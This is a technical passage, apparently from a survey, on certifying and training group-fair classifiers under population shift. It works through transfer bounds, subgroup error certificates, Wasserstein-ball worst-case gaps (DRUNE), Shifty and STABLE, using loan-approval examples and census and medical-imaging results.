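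These results are weaker evidence than they appear in the table. Changing the mix also changes the training data, so each method's two columns come from different networks. The German test sets contain only about 300 people, so SCC-VFL's 0.12% means roughly one changed decision in every three runs. A learned generator makes the edits, and a small flip rate may partly reflect small edits. For the income task, Wasif and colleagues resampled racial groups within California and did not test the networks in another state.

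Repeating the California experiment would take little computation. Wicker and colleagues' code is public, and Folktables offers 255 data sets per task, covering 50 states and Puerto Rico over five years. Certifying 1,000 people from each would require 255,000 interval passes per network, which a laptop can handle. Running an attack on the same people's records would take longer but would provide the missing lower bounds.

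## Group fairness under shift

Unlike the violation for an individual, a group gap depends on who else applies and, for some measures, on who repays. It can therefore grow when the population changes, even if the network treats each individual as before. A guarantee for a group statistic has to specify which parts of the population may change, and these differ between published guarantees.

### Which changes move a group gap

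Suppose a bank approves 80% of applicants who would repay and 20% of those who would not, and these rates are the same for women and men. If a share Q of a group would repay, the bank's approval rate for that group is

approval rate = 0.8 · Q + 0.2 · (1 − Q).

In the bank's home state, Q is 0.6 for both groups, so the bank approves 56% of each. The parity gap and the equalised odds gap are both zero.

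Both gaps compare rates calculated within each gender, so neither changes when the proportion of women among applicants changes, as long as the women and men who apply are otherwise the same as before. But if a recession lowers Q to 0.4 for women only, the bank approves 44% of women and 56% of men. The parity gap rises to 12 percentage points, while the equalised odds gap stays at zero. Both gaps can change if features change among people with the same gender and outcome, for example if more of the women who would repay have short credit histories.

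*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that changes in Q do not affect equalised odds but do change the parity gap, and that, apart from degenerate cases, no useful classifier can satisfy parity under two different sets of repayment rates. A group's approval rate changes by the change in Q times the difference between the group's true and false positive rates, so parity still holds only if this product is the same for both groups.

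The paper proposes estimating the new repayment rates from applications whose outcomes are still unknown, then resetting each group's threshold. On synthetic and semi-synthetic data, this restored parity with little loss of accuracy. Because the method corrects for a shift that has already happened, it gives no assurance before the first applications arrive.

### How far a gap can move

*Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* gives bounds for a finished classifier, so it describes an audit rather than a training method. If the repayment rate of group g changes by at most B_g and nothing else changes among people with the same outcome, then

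new parity gap ≤ old parity gap + Σ B_g · |true positive rate − false positive rate|,

where the sum runs over the two groups. In the recession example, the bound is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, which is exact. If men's repayment rate also fell by 0.2, the true gap would stay at zero but the bound would be 0.24, because it ignores the direction of each change. The bound also grows with accuracy. A bank with rates of 95% and 5% would get 0.18 for the same change in women's repayment rate.

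A second bound covers changes in features. Let ω(x) be how many times as common applicants like x are in the new population as in the old one, within their group. If the bank approves a share β of the group, then

change in approval rate ≤ √(β(1 − β) · variance of ω).

This follows because the change equals the covariance between ω and the decision, and a covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations. Suppose the bank approves half of all women, and the new population has 20% more of one half of them and 20% fewer of the other. The variance of ω is then 0.04, so the approval rate can change by at most 10 percentage points. If the bank approves exactly the half that became more common, the rate rises by that maximum, from 50% to 60%. The paper states the result for populations in which the link between features and outcomes stays the same, but the parity bound holds without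 that condition because its proof doesn't involve outcomes. The bound fails if the new population includes kinds of applicants who were absent from the old one, because ω is infinite for them.

The paper also considers applicants who change their features in response to the bank's rule, but the published formula gives too low a bound for this case. Suppose a feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the threshold is 0.5, and men up to 0.1 below the threshold try to raise their value. Their chance of success falls linearly from 100% at the threshold to zero at 0.1 below it, so 5% of all men cross it. If women cannot do the same, the parity gap grows by 0.05, but the formula allows only 0.017. It omits the square root in the general theorem, which would raise the bound to 0.129.

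The real-world test used about 1.6 million US census records and linear classifiers, with separate thresholds for men and women, to predict incomes above $50,000. Across states, the features had shifted far more than the label, with a divergence score of 0.255 for race and 0.0001 for income, so the paper applied the bound for feature shift. For parity, this bound was useful only at some thresholds. For equalised odds, the bound lay above the observed gaps and was tighter for accurate classifiers. Between 2014 and 2018, when the label had shifted more, the bound for repayment rates (here, rates of high income) also lay above the real change in the parity gap and was of the same order of magnitude.

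### The worst error in a fair population

*Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2022) instead bounds the classifier's average error on the worst population that lies within a set distance of the original and has the same rate of positive outcomes in every group. A classifier that has learned the bias in its training data should do badly on some such population.

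They compare populations using the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical populations to 1 for populations that do not overlap. At a distance of 0.2, the probability of any event differs by at most 0.28 between the two populations.

In the simpler version, only the sizes of four subgroups change: women who would repay, women who would not, and the same for men. Because repayment must be independent of gender in the new population, each subgroup's share is a product kₛ · rᵧ, where kₛ is the share of gender s and rᵧ the share of outcome y. The certificate is then

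max Σ kₛ rᵧ Eₛᵧ, subject to Σ √(pₛᵧ kₛ rᵧ) ≥ 1 − ρ²,

where E is the classifier's error rate in each subgroup, p is the subgroup's original share and ρ is the permitted distance. The problem is convex, so standard software solves it quickly. If all four subgroups start at 25%, with an error of 30% for women who would repay and 10% for everyone else, the average error is 15%. At ρ = 0.1 the certificate is 17.2%, which the classifier reaches when women and people who would repay each make up 60% of applicants.

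The harder version also lets features change within subgroups. Kang and colleagues bound the resulting error using its mean and variance in each subgroup, then solve about 40,000 small convex problems, one for each cell of a 200-by-200 grid. Neither version uses the network's internal structure, so the time needed does not depend on network size.

Both versions were tested on six data sets, using ordinary networks with two hidden layers of 20 neurons. The tests compared the certificates with results on 30,000 artificially generated populations. When only subgroup sizes changed, the worst of these populations usually came close to the certificate. The table gives certificates for the Adult data. The "even" network is hypothetical and has an error of 14.8% in every subgroup.

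| Hellinger distance | Sizes change: ordinary | Sizes change: even | Features change too: ordinary | Features change too: even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.182 | 0.148 | 0.274 | 0.266 |
| 0.2 | 0.243 | 0.148 | 0.414 | 0.407 |
| 0.3 | 0.297 | 0.148 | 0.559 | 0.553 |
| 0.4 | 0.349 | 0.148 | 0.701 | 0.695 |
| 0.5 | 0.397 | 0.148 | 0.828 | 0.824 |

When features can change, the two networks get almost the same certified bound, so we can learn little about their fairness from it. At a distance of 0.2, the bound already exceeds the roughly 25% error from predicting that everyone is a low earner.

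The other certificate differs clearly between the networks, but not only because of unfairness. For example, a bank that rejects 40% of those who would repay and approves 5% of those who would not, regardless of gender, satisfies equalised odds perfectly. Its certificate still rises with ρ, because the new population can contain more people who would repay. Ordinary networks on Adult misclassify many more high earners than low earners, which probably explains much of the increase from 0.182 to 0.397.

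Kang and colleagues connect their certificate to group gaps. If the error is at most ε in every subgroup of the new population, neither the parity gap nor the equalised odds gap can exceed ε there. But the certificates in the table limit the average error, which can be small while one subgroup's error is large. They also cover only populations whose groups have equal outcome rates, so they do not apply if women and men repay at different rates in the bank's next state.

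This is also an audit of networks trained without a fairness term. Kang and colleagues suggest that others could add the certificate to the training loss.

### The worst gap in a Wasserstein ball

In *From Fragile to Certified*, Ehyaei and colleagues bound the group gap itself over a Wasserstein ball. They give each approved man the value 1/w₁ and each approved woman −1/w₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the shares of men and women in the population, and everyone else the value 0. The average of these values, f, is the difference in approval rates. The duality theorem for Wasserstein balls then gives the worst case:

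max average of f = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λγᵖ + average over z of max over z′ of [f(z′) − λ · c(z, z′)ᵖ] }.

Here γ is the radius, p is the order of the Wasserstein distance and c is the transport cost from person z to person z′. The formula replaces the limit on the distance with a penalty weighted by λ, which is the same step that repairs the bound for individual fairness.

The method assumes that changing anyone's protected attribute or outcome has infinite cost, so every population in the ball has the same proportions of each gender and outcome as the original. Without this assumption, w₁ and w₂ would vary across populations, and the gap would no longer be a simple average.

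The assumption is less restrictive than it looks. Parity and equalised odds gaps depend only on rates within groups, so a population with more women has the same gap as one reweighted to the original proportions. A bank can therefore reweight the new applicants before measuring how far their distribution has shifted. The method cannot handle incorrect records of gender or repayment.

To widen the gap in men's favour, the worst shift moves rejected men across the approval boundary and approved women back across it. Only their distances to the boundary matter. If dᵢ is the distance for person i, the largest possible increase in the gap is

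max (1/N) Σ ξᵢ / w(i), subject to (1/N) Σ ξᵢ dᵢᵖ ≤ γᵖ and 0 ≤ ξᵢ ≤ 1,

where w(i) is the population share of that person's gender, ξᵢ is the part of the person's weight that moves, and the sums cover rejected men and approved women. Ehyaei and colleagues call this increase the fairness regulariser. A second calculation with the genders swapped covers a gap in women's favour.

The solution is to move people across the decision boundary, starting with those who add the most to the gap per unit of budget, until the budget runs out. Suppose there are 50 men and 50 women, and the bank approves 30 men and 25 women, a gap of 0.10. With γ = 0.01 and p = 1, the total budget is 1. Five rejected men are each 0.05 from the boundary and five approved women are each 0.10 from it, so moving all ten uses 0.75. If the next person is 0.5 away, the remaining 0.25 moves half of that person's weight. Each full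 move adds 1/50 to the gap, so the worst gap is 0.10 + 10.5/50 = 0.31.

Each person affects the gap more in a smaller group. Moving one woman across the decision boundary changes the gap by 0.10 if there are ten women, compared with 0.02 if there are 50. If every person can move by at most γ, a simple upper limit on the increase in the gap is the share of people within γ of the boundary divided by the smaller group's share of the population.

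People close to the boundary also make the gap sensitive to tiny shifts. If nobody is near the boundary, the increase in the gap shrinks in proportion to γᵖ as the radius γ shrinks. If the population extends right up to the boundary, the increase shrinks only like γ^(p/(p+1)), so with p = 1 a radius 100 times smaller makes the increase only 10 times smaller.

The distance to the boundary has an exact formula for a linear classifier, but for a neural network the published algorithm, DRUNE, searches for the nearest boundary point with Newton's method. The search can settle on a point farther away, which makes the distance too large and the calculated gap too small, so the result is not a certificate. Interval arithmetic could fix this by finding a box around each applicant in which the decision provably stays the same. Using the radius of that box as the distance would be safe, although the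 result might be loose.

The main experiment used HELOC, a data set of applications for home equity credit. Ehyaei and colleagues drew 1,000 records and trained a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with as wide a margin as possible. They computed the worst gap at γ = 0.01 and p = 2 and repeated this 10,000 times, though their appendix lists a radius of 0.001 and 1,000 runs. The worst gap was usually larger than the gap on the full data set. Because the samples came from that data set, the experiment tests protection against sampling error, not against a real change of population.

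To protect against sampling error, the radius must be at least α/√N for N people, where α depends on the classifier family. This minimum shrinks much faster with more data than the radius needed to contain the whole population, but the theorem doesn't give a numerical value for α. Ehyaei and colleagues say they did not set out to design a training algorithm, though others could use their regulariser as a training constraint.

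### Training with a guarantee for new proportions

Shifty (Giguere et al., 2022) makes the guarantee part of training. It fits a candidate model on one part of the data and tests it on the rest. The user specifies how far the proportions of demographic groups may change, and Shifty computes an upper confidence limit on unfairness for the worst mix in that range. It returns the model if the limit is below the user's threshold and otherwise returns none. FARE's confidence bound, by contrast, holds only for the population the data came from.

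Shift can also change the proportions of groups other than the protected ones. Suppose a bank approves 60% of young women and young men, but 30% of older women and 50% of older men, and both genders have the same age mix. The gender gap is then 0.2 times the share of older applicants, or 4 percentage points if 20% are older and 8 points if 40% are. If the user allows the older share to reach 40%, Shifty has to test the model at 40%. With 1,000 test records for each combination of age and gender, the upper 95% confidence limit on the gap is about 10.6 points, so a user who tolerates 10 points gets no model even though the true worst gap is 8.

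Buchner, Schutte and colleagues, in *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, repeated the experiments with the original code. Their results supported the claim that Shifty reliably guarantees fairness under demographic shift, but they could not confirm that, with enough data, it does so without losing accuracy. They also found differences between the settings in the paper and those in the code.

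Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, train for changes in the protected groups' own proportions. If group 1 makes up a share π of the population, and the classifier approves a share r₀ of group 0 and r₁ of group 1, the overall approval rate is

r₀ + π · (r₁ − r₀).

Its slope in π is the parity gap. The gap itself does not depend on π, so a classifier that satisfies parity in one mix satisfies it in every other. Their method, STABLE, goes further and keeps the overall approval rate near a target t. It trains logistic regressions on differently weighted versions of the data, then finds the mixture with the lowest estimated loss that meets

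average over π of (approval rate − t)² ≤ b².

This constraint limits both the parity gap and how far the approval rate can be from its target. If π is spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.9, its standard deviation is 0.23. With b = 0.02 and ignoring sampling error, the parity gap is at most 0.02/0.23 = 0.087, and the approval rate stays within 0.055 of the target for every π in that range. Sampling error adds terms to both bounds that shrink with more data.

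The methods differ in what they allow to change and what they guarantee.

| Method | Role | What may change | What the guarantee requires | What it bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer bounds | Audit | Outcome rates or features | A known limit on the change | Group gap |
| Subgroup certificate | Audit | Subgroup sizes, or features too | Equal outcome rates in the new population | Average error |
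| DRUNE | Audit | Features | Correct groups and outcomes, exact distances | Group gap |
| Shifty | Training and test | Demographic proportions | No change within each demographic group | Chosen fairness measure, with high confidence |
| STABLE | Training | Protected groups' proportions | No change within each group | Group gap and approval rate |

### Debiased models in new populations

Most debiasing methods don't guarantee fairness when the population changes. Yang and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2024) tested such methods on models that diagnose disease from medical images, including chest X-rays from six data sets around the world. Debiasing reduced the fairness gaps on data like the training data, but the models with the best trade-off between fairness and performance on that data were often not the best on images from elsewhere. Models whose internal representations carried less demographic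 information tended to be fairer in the new settings.

Measured gaps can be unstable even without a shift. In a separate experiment on eight data sets, Ehyaei and colleagues trained classifiers on 10,000 random samples of 1,000 people each and found large swings in parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds. The gaps also varied widely when they kept one classifier and redrew only the test sample. Some of this variation is unavoidable, because with 500 women and 500 men and approval rates near 50%, sampling alone moves the parity gap by about 6 percentage points in either direction. A debiased model with a measured gap of 2 points on one such sample could easily have a gap of 7 points on the next.

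### The same shift for both kinds of method

Taturyan and colleagues compared STABLE with two standard methods that have no guarantee for new proportions. One adds a fairness constraint to training, and the other adjusts the predictions afterwards. They tested all three over the same range of fairness settings and averaged the results on Adult and Compas over ten random seeds.

On Compas, STABLE had a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than the other methods, for both parity and equal opportunity. On Adult, the methods effectively tied on equal opportunity, with accuracies within half a percentage point of each other and no difference in fairness beyond the variation between seeds. For parity on Adult, STABLE lost more accuracy than the other methods at low levels of unfairness. One possible reason is that its constraint also fixes the overall approval rate, which rules out some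 classifiers that are both fair and accurate. STABLE also minimises an upper bound on the mixture's loss, not the loss itself.

The shift in these two tests only reweighted the groups, which cannot change a parity gap, so the comparison shows which method was fairer before the shift. STABLE's clear advantage was in keeping the overall approval rate near its target, which the other methods were not trained to do.

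Taturyan and colleagues tested STABLE and other methods on a real shift in census data. They trained income classifiers on data from California, with race as the protected attribute, and applied them to 11 other states. At the same fairness setting, STABLE's accuracy was overall comparable to or higher than that of the other methods. Its rate of positive predictions stayed closest to the target in every state, while the rates of the two standard methods fell below the target in states with a high share of White residents. STABLE's rate also varied somewhat, because states differ in more than their racial mix.

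However, distance from the target is an imperfect measure of fairness, because a classifier can move away from the target without treating any group worse. The target is the average prediction for California, and an accurate classifier should predict high income for a smaller share of people in a state with lower incomes.

To find the source of STABLE's advantage, Taturyan and colleagues replaced its objective with one that guards against the worst case across group proportions. The approval rate then hardly changed with the racial mix but stayed far from the target. Much of STABLE's result therefore comes from its explicit target, not from robustness to shift alone.

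For individual fairness, Wicker and colleagues' California networks were tested on the same new populations as SenSR and had much smaller certificates, although the interval bound favours networks trained with it. The group fairness comparison avoids this bias by measuring every method's gap directly, but its certified method is a mixture of logistic regressions, not a neural network.
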